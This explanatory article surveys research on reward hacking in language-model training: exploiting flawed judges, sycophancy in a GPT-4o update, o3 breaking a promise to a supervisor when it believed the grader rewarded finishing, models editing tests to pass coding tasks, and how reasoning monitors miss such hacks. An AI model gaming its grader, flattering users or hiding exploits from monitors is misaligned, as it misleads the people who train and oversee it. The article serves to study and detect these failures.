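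In the second, more serious case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

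Here the outside evaluators were people, and many of them missed the problem too. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later.

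## Can one predict and detect which quirk a policy will adopt?

Both of those habits reached users before OpenAI had traced their causes. Ideally, developers would know before training which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit, or at least notice during training. Researchers have made some progress on both, mostly with small models and with flaws they planted themselves.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues rank a judge's errors by combining two rates that a developer can measure before training: how often the starting policy produces a given pattern ($p$), and how often the judge wrongly accepts it ($f$). With $N$ answers per training step, the pattern earns on average

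$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,f$$

undeserved rewards per step. At 256 answers a step, a pattern that the policy produces 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1. If the judge accepts a pattern every time but the policy produces it once in 10,000 answers, the exposure is only 0.026.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from the judge, which was given the correct answer and checked whether the policy's answer matched it. The study covers 14 types of text that contain no mathematics but that such judges sometimes accept, including bare claims that the answer is correct and fake system messages.

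The untrained policy almost never writes these patterns, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers. So before the reinforcement learning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the fine-tuning data. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so that each pattern was rare in one version and more common in another while the judge's errors stayed the same.

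The 36 main runs used seven judges. Of these, 24 tested four of the judges with each of the three versions of the policy, on both hard and easy problems. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no planted patterns.

In all 12 runs where the policy exploited its judge, the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. That pattern was also the one the judge most often accepted in 6 of these runs, and the one the policy most often produced in 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. That cut-off came from the first four judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three.

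Lyu and colleagues tested the idea more directly in six further runs. In each, they planted just two patterns, chosen so that one was more common and the judge accepted the other more readily. Here are two of those runs, both with the same judge.

| Run | Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | First to take off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes, at step 60 |
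| A | Unsupported explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| B | Unsupported explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes, at step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Auditing only the judge would have led to the wrong prediction in run A, as would auditing only the policy in run B.

Exposure also roughly predicts when a pattern will take off. In the main runs, a pattern took off at a step close to 281 divided by its exposure, so the pattern in the first example should take off around step 90. In the two-pattern runs, patterns took off earlier, at 62 to 73 per cent of the predicted step, but still within the margin of error the researchers had recorded beforehand.

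Two of the judges are another example of why agreement scores are a poor guide. One had a balanced accuracy of 97.9 per cent on the policy's answers, and the other had 93.3 per cent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the patterns the policy was producing.

### Patches and takeovers

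A developer could use such a forecast to block the pattern that the policy is predicted to adopt. Lyu and colleagues tried this by repeating two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern adopted the first time. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. A developer would need to block every pattern with a high exposure, or fix the judge.

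Exposure also predicts only which pattern takes off first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern took off later and had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only between 0.89 and 1.46. Once the first pattern fills most of the policy's answers, a second can gain only if the judge accepts it even more often. Across all the experiments, every pattern that took off later had a higher false-acceptance rate than the first. Longer runs therefore favor the patterns that the judge most often wrongly accepts, provided the policy still occasionally produces them.

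### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation happened on problems that the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, computes its updates. It samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours that answer.

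Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, giving each accepted answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is $q$, and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts, and 0.54 if the judge accepts six. A trick that works when every honest attempt has failed therefore changes the policy far more than the same trick alongside correct answers. At the start of the actual runs, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems.

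On easy problems, many tricks don't increase the policy's reward. If the judge accepts 64 per cent of the policy's ordinary answers, a pattern it accepts 61 per cent of the time does slightly worse than average, and training will tend to suppress it. Lyu and colleagues account for this in a second score, which replaces $f$ with $f$ minus the acceptance rate of ordinary answers, all divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The second score is no different at predicting which pattern will win, but it is better at identifying patterns that will never become common.

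These results come from one small policy, one kind of problem and 14 patterns that were known in advance. The planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, but only 3 to 3.8 per cent in the two-pattern runs. Training used no KL penalty, so the 1.92 cut-off probably wouldn't apply to a run that has one.

Without planted patterns, the policy didn't exploit its judge within 300 steps. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly found that Qwen models learned to exploit coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. So the experiment provides good evidence about which flaw becomes dominant when a policy already produces several, but little evidence about how often policies produce several without planting.

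### Predicting when a known hack will take over

Exposure compares patterns within one run. Comparing two training recipes is harder, because the same starting policy can behave very differently under each. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3 models learned to solve coding problems with known loopholes in the grading. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half the answers were hacks. Policies that rarely hacked before training sometimes reached onset earlier than policies that had hacked more often. The order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate also changed when onset occurred.

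Their simulator leaves out the language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws a batch of outcomes, adjusts the probabilities by a rule learned from real runs, and repeats. After being fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under new recipes with a typical error of 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five full runs of the target recipe were off by 23.5 per cent, because the onset varies so much from run to run.

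Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to search for a better order for the same problems, and the policy trained for nearly twice as long before hacking took over. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made matters worse. The method needs a program that can recognise the hack, so it can't be used to predict one that nobody has thought of. The rewards came from automatic tests, and nobody has yet tried the simulator with a language-model judge.

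### Planting a bias to find the onset

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector flagged it in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with CHERRL, a training environment with a known bias. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second checks only for a chosen quirk, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward when it finds that quirk. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately. They date the onset of hacking to the point in training where the bonus has clearly begun to raise the average reward and the quirk is common among top-scoring answers.

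The policy, Qwen3 4B, learned the quirk in six of eight settings, at very different speeds.

| Task | Planted quirk | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Favoured phrase | 0.91 | 91 |
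| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio measures whether the quirk appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. If 20 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or 0.58. In both tasks, quirks with lower ratios had a later onset, probably because a quirk found in good answers also benefits from the rewards those answers deserve. Lyu and colleagues' definition of exposure counts only undeserved rewards. This is reasonable for answers with no mathematics in them, but it would miss this effect in essays or medical advice.

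In the two settings where the policy never learned the quirk, the researchers suspect the quirk was too rare for the policy to find in the time available. That fits the exposure explanation, but they didn't test their suspicion.

Most quirks spread quickly once found. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3 4B produced only 66 per cent of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other quirks. A larger bonus didn't make this format spread faster.

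### Detecting the onset from the logs

The researchers then gave several detectors the training logs, with the separate scores removed, and asked when the hacking began.

| Detector | Onsets found | Total error in those runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| General coding agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| General coding agents (three Claude models) | 6 of 6 | 269 to 420 |
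| Monitor reading the policy's reasoning (Qwen3.5-plus) | 3 of 6 | 217 |
| The same monitor, also shown the scores | 3 of 6 | 300 |

The purpose-built agent compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a candidate quirk, measures how common it was at different steps, and then narrows down when it increased. The reasoning monitor uses the same language model but evaluates each sampled step separately. It missed the quirk in all three medical runs. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one and answers from earlier in training didn't.

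Comparing only the beginning and the end isn't enough either. An early version of the agent did that in one run and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

The purpose-built agent costs about five US cents per run, so there is little reason not to use something like it. But it read complete logs, so it could see what the quirk eventually became. An agent watching a live run would have to recognise the quirk while it was still rare. Each of the six test runs also contained exactly one planted quirk, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms in runs without a quirk, or how it would handle several quirks at once.

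### Learning to serve the grader

Each quirk described so far has been a specific habit that the policy stumbled on and training reinforced. A capable policy could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It doesn't require misbehaviour, because a reward-seeking policy will act identically to one that does what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

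To tell a reward-seeking model from one that serves its users, Apollo Research and OpenAI change what the model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader rewards coding style A and users prefer the opposite style, B. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped, then measure how much more often the first copy uses style A than the second does. The difference should be negative if the model serves its users, because each copy follows the users' preference, and it is large and positive if the model seeks reward. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well because models often recognise that as a test.

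Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
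| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty caused the larger change. Its good behaviour under that belief depended on the grader's preference rather than its developers'.

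Training on specific hacks seems to encourage the general tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests, a hack the invented documents never mentioned. In a simple choice between two coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

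A policy like this makes any forecast based on exposure less reliable, because it might produce a pattern as soon as it learns, or wrongly infers, that its judge favors that pattern. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one o3 training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the increase was clear on some of those tasks and uncertain on others.

### What to monitor during training

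The easiest signals to collect come from the answers. A program can count known patterns at every step, and a sudden change in length is worth investigating even if no known pattern appears. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, answers became so short after a takeover that a run finished in 2.7 hours instead of at least 5.5. With rubrics, answers may grow longer instead, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Neither signal would catch a new quirk that doesn't change the length, such as a wrong sum in an otherwise normal solution.

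Reading the policy's reasoning catches some deliberate hacks but misses many early ones. EleutherAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on examples of coding exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5 per cent of 56 successful exploits contained no such word, compared with 16.7 per cent of 192 later on. The early exploits looked like accidents, but deliberate hacks can also go unmentioned. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent.

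One can also look for hacks before they are common enough to observe. EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with a few words taken from a copy trained to exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. Early in training, these estimates of the exploit rate were far too low, at first by a factor of about 100,000. Their upward trend identified which exploits would become common, but mostly because the test compared a model trained on exploits with models that weren't.

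Another approach is to alter the answers and see how the score changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a test that turns paragraphs into bullet points, or the reverse, without changing the meaning, and separately changes the wording while keeping the layout. If layout accounts for most of the score, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. On summaries graded by GPT-4, the full system, which also uses some human ratings, caught 79 per cent of the answers that people considered gamed, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. A layout test can't catch a quirk in the content, such as an invented rule that justifies a refusal.

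The remaining method is to compare with an outside evaluator, which can catch a quirk without anyone having to guess what it is. In Akter and colleagues' summarisation runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the drop was large enough to trigger an alarm by the fourth checkpoint. In a communication game, a probe listener can also show whether the messages still carry their information.

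If the outside evaluator is another language model, it should be used alongside an exact test. In the CHERRL experiments, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following precise instructions, while a policy trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, which is graded by a model, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

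## Does language drift when no model judges it?

Most of the quirks described so far raised a score given by another model. Studying training without a judge is one way to find out how much of the drift the judge causes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the policy's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against tests. The policy usually writes out its reasoning first, and that text doesn't affect the reward. If the reasoning still becomes hard to read, a judge's scores can't be the cause.

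### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early case is DeepSeek's model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first had the model imitate thousands of readable examples. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, the language became steadily less consistent without this reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, the smaller model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

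Language mixing may not be drift, since bilingual people do it too. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found less mixing in R1-Zero than in R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9 per cent of its answers to Chinese problems, and R1 in 27.1 per cent. They think this may be because they always took the model's most probable next word instead of sampling. The link with RLVR was much stronger in another family of models. A Qwen model trained on human examples and preferences mixed languages on 8.8 per cent of Chinese problems, and a related model trained with RLVR did so on 77.4 per cent.

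### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller set out to prove what this kind of training allows. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, they define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Human language is the first argument of this divergence, so drift is large when the model rarely writes things that people write, and infinite when the model gives zero probability to something a person might write.

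**RLVR sets no upper limit on drift.** The reward depends only on the total probability of the right answer, so the policy can choose what reasoning to write before it as freely as a speaker chooses among equivalent codes. The proof uses a policy that always gives the right answer, but only after the text that people would be least likely to write. Blending this policy into the starting model in growing proportions never lowers the reward, so training could follow that path, and the drift along it grows without limit.

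**Imitation limits how far a model's language can drift.** In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples, including their reasoning. Training never increases the model's average loss on these examples, so the model can't end up further from them than it started. Since the examples are a fixed divergence away from human language, the model's drift has a finite bound. The bound may be large, and a particular imitation run can still drift more than a particular RLVR run.

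**However loose a limit on drift is, a looser one would allow a higher reward.** To prove this, take the best policy within the limit and blend in a little of the perfect policy, which always gives the right answer. The blend earns more reward, so it must lie outside the limit. Otherwise, the first policy would not have been the best one within it.

### Why the third theorem doesn't rule out readable reasoning

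Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers can't make the reasoning of frontier models easier to monitor without harming performance. This doesn't follow, because their definition counts accuracy as drift. People sometimes give wrong answers and the perfect policy never does, so its drift is infinite even if it writes perfect English.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people and the model write identical reasoning about it. People then give the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the model gives the wrong one with probability $\delta$. The model's drift is

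$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-\delta}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{\delta}.$$

The drift is zero if the model errs as often as people do, 0.14 if it errs once in a hundred times, and 1.06 if it errs once in a million. The reasoning is the same in all three cases. In this example, limiting drift might reduce accuracy very little, since a model held to a drift of 1.06 could still be right 999,999 times in a million.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this is still language drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so if a model kept writing that reasoning but then gave the right answer, its words would no longer mean what they originally meant.

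That would be real drift, much like "Mike has a hat" in the picture game. But the model could also drift by writing correct reasoning that people can easily follow and rarely come up with, because the definition measures how often people write a text rather than whether they understand it. Suppose one person in a thousand finds a valid proof and everyone else makes the same mistake, while a model writes the valid proof 99 times in 100 and makes the mistake once. Its drift is about 4.6, although a competent reader could check every line.

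The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a policy would lose under a realistic limit. Sullivan and Koller say this probably depends on the task, and they haven't yet tested the theorem in an experiment.

### Familiar and novel tasks

Their experiments test a different idea, that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If a model can already solve a problem, reinforcement learning only has to make the successful behaviour more frequent, so the language should change little. On an unfamiliar task, the model has to find new behaviour, and its writing may change in the process.

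Sullivan and Koller trained three small pretrained models on school mathematics problems, using RLVR or imitation of human solutions, with five runs of each. To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90 per cent of the way through. Three other small models then tried to guess the policy's answer without seeing the question. In a second version, the other runs of the same model with the same kind of training did the guessing.

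| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, other runs as readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

(The first row counts a problem as correct if either the first or the last answer was right. The gap is the area between the two legibility curves, and a negative number means that the RLVR text was harder to follow.)

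Qwen could already solve most of the problems. Its main fault was that it kept writing after it had answered and made up new questions, while the program marked only its last answer. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. As predicted, its reasoning stayed as legible after RLVR as after imitation, while Llama's and Gemma's became less legible. The results with outside readers were similar when the researchers compared equally accurate versions.

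The drift was mild, and a human reader can follow both of these examples from the Llama model trained with RLVR. In a problem about a \$100 visit to a dog groomer, it called the \$100 "the cost of the dog" but still calculated the discount correctly. Elsewhere it wrote 2 − 25 = 23 instead of 25 − 2 = 23.

This is fairly weak evidence about novelty, because the task was familiar to only one model, Qwen, which differs from the other two in many other ways. The test also measures more than language, since reasoning in plain English would score badly if the decisive calculation came late. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses a similar test, notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently and that reasoning can read smoothly while skipping a crucial step.

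Sullivan and Koller also conclude that each RLVR run develops its own language, because the Llama and Gemma RLVR runs understood one another less well than the imitation runs did. This is plausible, but the imitation runs would be expected to understand one another because they had all copied the same human solutions. Outside readers also found the RLVR text harder, and by a wider margin. A more direct test would check whether each run reads its own text better than it reads another run's.

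### What readable reasoning costs

If readability necessarily reduced reward, restoring it should lower accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They deleted the answer from a policy's reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini guess it twice, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient by itself if the two guesses matched.

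After RLVR, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote less sufficient reasoning on 17 of the 40 tasks. On some, its accuracy rose while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. The reasoning probably became vague because the model could answer without it, not because it had turned into a private code. Where the reasoning ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the model's answer, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

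Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks where the model's reasoning was very poor, they first trained it to imitate explanations written by o3-mini. With 512 examples, sufficiency reached about 0.75 by the end of RLVR, compared with less than 0.1 without examples, and accuracy was also higher. The examples may have taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to explain them, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of readability on accuracy. The second remedy, adding a reward for sufficient reasoning, tests that effect better. It made the reasoning clearer while accuracy stayed about the same. This reward brings a judge back into training, and a policy could earn it by just repeating the question, but sufficiency still improved on a stricter measure that removed such repetition.

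On these tasks, the largest gains in accuracy tended to come with clearer reasoning. This is some evidence against the idea that learning new behaviour makes language drift, although a large gain doesn't prove that a task was new to the model.

Experiments on language mixing had similar results. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on puzzles in 11 languages, with a reward for reasoning either in English or in the language of the question. Models rewarded for English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher, depending on the model. The difference was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or Chinese. Since both rewards kept the language consistent, the difference is mostly due to models reasoning worse in languages they know less well.

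Other results vary with the method, but keeping reasoning readable usually lowers accuracy only slightly, and sometimes not at all. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that a language-consistency reward lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which such a reward restored consistency in a small model that had lost it completely, without reducing accuracy. When Li and colleagues blocked a model from using English on Chinese problems, it scored 5.6 points lower on one mathematics test but higher on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser language mixing had no significant effect on accuracy.

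### Illegible reasoning in larger models

Some frontier models write much stranger reasoning than these small ones. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment from an evaluation of GPT-5 that includes stray punctuation and the phrase "Ear illusions." Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"), reports on the work of Bronson Schoen, who reads such text professionally at Apollo Research. Words such as "illusions" and "marinade" became much more frequent during training. Schoen estimates that they keep roughly their English meaning a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. Schoen thinks this happens because nothing in the training pushes the reasoning towards standard English.

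Such passages aren't typical of all current models. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the reasoning of several frontier models, and the reasoning was mostly complete and easy to follow. In 2026, OpenAI likewise described models' reasoning as generally interpretable.

The text that users see has changed too. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) found that frontier models overuse rare word combinations, nouns turned into verbs, and other constructions known to slow readers down. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated", which means only owners can merge. Clark and colleagues blame training for mathematics, code and reasoning, which favours dense text over successful communication, according to *AI writing has become harder to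 read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026). That is a reasonable guess, but commercial models usually learn from several kinds of reward, so we can't tell from their habits what RLVR does alone.

### What a judge adds

A checker that looks only at the answer lets the policy write its reasoning in almost any way, but the answer still has to be right. A judge that can be fooled removes that requirement. In Wang's experiment with school mathematics, training on correct answers raised accuracy, while training against the weakest judge lowered it. DeepSeek saw a similar problem with a reward model for helpfulness: the policy's reward rose while its performance in programming contests fell. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this kind of reward hacking as a reason for not using reward models to train R1-Zero's reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's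 1,700 steps.

A judge's errors also give drift a direction. Under RLVR, an odd phrase earns nothing extra unless it helps the policy reach the right answer, so which phrases spread may depend partly on chance. A judge directly rewards the phrases it overrates, which is why Lyu and colleagues could predict which one would spread first. An automatic checker with a loophole has the same effect, as in the coding experiments.

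If the judge scores only the final answer, the policy's reasoning is as unconstrained as under RLVR, and its answers can also drift towards the judge's errors. A judge that also reads the reasoning can penalise gibberish, but it may then reward reasoning that is clear and wrong. The policy that fooled Liu and colleagues' judges with invented rules used fluent English.

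## Does updating the judge during training help or harm?

A frozen judge keeps accepting the same trick throughout training. Updating the judge could teach it to reject the trick, but can also teach it to go along with the policy, as happened with the listener that understood "Mike has a hat".

Whether updating the judge helps or harms depends largely on what the judge learns from. Developers can update it with information from outside the two models, such as fresh human labels, answers that a program has checked, or a fixed collection of reference texts. A judge that learns only from the policy's outputs and its own verdicts gets no outside information. Updating has mostly helped when the judge had such information, although only two of the experiments below tested the result on people.

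### How judges age

A frozen judge can become less accurate even if no policy is trained against it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick which of two answers to a question was correct. Some judges were trained on answers from older models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42 to 50 per cent.

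Judges trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of that drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But judges trained on the newer answers did better on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data also contributed.

Retraining had little effect on the judges' performance on old answers, where the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. Judges had more trouble with questions that were absent from their training, doing worse on them in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. A judge retrained on the policy's training prompts may therefore be less reliable on other prompts.

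The problems had known answers, so these accuracy figures don't depend on another model's judgments. But no policy trained against these judges. A policy rewarded for finding a judge's errors could do more damage than the judge becoming outdated.

### Refitting the reward model on new labels

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting human preferences during training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model is first trained on the starting policy's answers, few of which are very good, so its high scores become unreliable as the policy improves. Developers therefore have the current policy generate new pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, retrain the reward model, and train the policy against it. They repeat these steps, which is slow and expensive.

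Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a gold reward model in place of people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and most of the reward models 70 million. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

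Reward models trained on all the labels collected so far did best. Those trained only on the latest batch still clearly beat the first round's reward model, even though that batch was no larger than the first round's. Fresh labels therefore helped even when there were no more of them.

The most reliable approach also restarted the policy from the original model each round and trained it against the new reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Improving the judge may therefore come too late if the policy has already learned to exploit a worse one.

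The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so no outside evaluator confirmed these gains. The experiment shows that a reward model can be updated to match the gold model's judgments, but not whether people would prefer the resulting policy.

### Learning from checked answers

When a question has a known answer, a program can supply the labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such a program. In a test on mathematics answers, 96 per cent of the answers the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of all correct answers, because it often failed to extract answers in unusual formats.

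A reward model is better at handling unusual formats, so Hong and colleagues used one to score the policy and used the program to keep it accurate. At each step, the reward model scores the policy's answers and the policy trains on those scores. For each question, the method then picks an answer that the program accepts, has a language model rewrite it so that it ends in a wrong result, and trains the reward model to reduce

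$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{right})-R(\text{wrong})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score, and 0.13 if the right one scores 2 higher.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Checking program alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
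| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper gives 38.9 for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

Updating the reward model during training prevented a collapse. The training reward stayed around 0.5 with the co-trained reward model, but rose to nearly 1 with the frozen one while accuracy fell. The policy trained with the co-trained model also improved when scored against the benchmarks' known answers. However, the co-trained reward model beat the checking program by only about half a point, which could easily be noise.

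On a fixed test, the frozen reward model scored 89.4 per cent and the co-trained one stayed near 89.7 per cent throughout training. It isn't clear why the updates closed the loopholes, since the wrong answers used in them were altered versions of correct answers, not exploits the policy had found.

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a judge that marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect before giving an overall verdict. The judge earns a reward when its overall verdict agrees with an exact check of the answer. The policy earns a reward for a correct answer and another for the steps the judge approves, with the weight on the second shrinking during training. Even if the judge wrongly approves its steps, the policy still loses reward when its answer is wrong.

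After 200 policy updates, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1 per cent on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0 per cent for a policy trained on the exact check alone. Some of these sets are small, but the score also rose from 74.6 to 81.4 per cent on the set with 500 problems. These gains were also measured against known answers.

An experiment on a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, separated the effect of updating the judge from the effect of having one. The policy trained with a co-trained judge did best. The policy trained with a frozen judge ended up worse than one trained without a judge, because the frozen judge's mistakes about individual steps misled it early in training.

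### Critics that look for errors

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and checking every one takes a lot of work. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to find the claim most likely to be wrong. The policy writes a biography, the critic picks a claim, and a separate tool, FactScore, checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.

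A text passes every check exactly when it passes the check it is most likely to fail. If $R(a,c)$ is 1 when answer $a$ passes check $c$ and 0 otherwise, the policy $\pi$ and the critic $\kappa$ are therefore working on opposite sides of one problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(a,c)\big].$$

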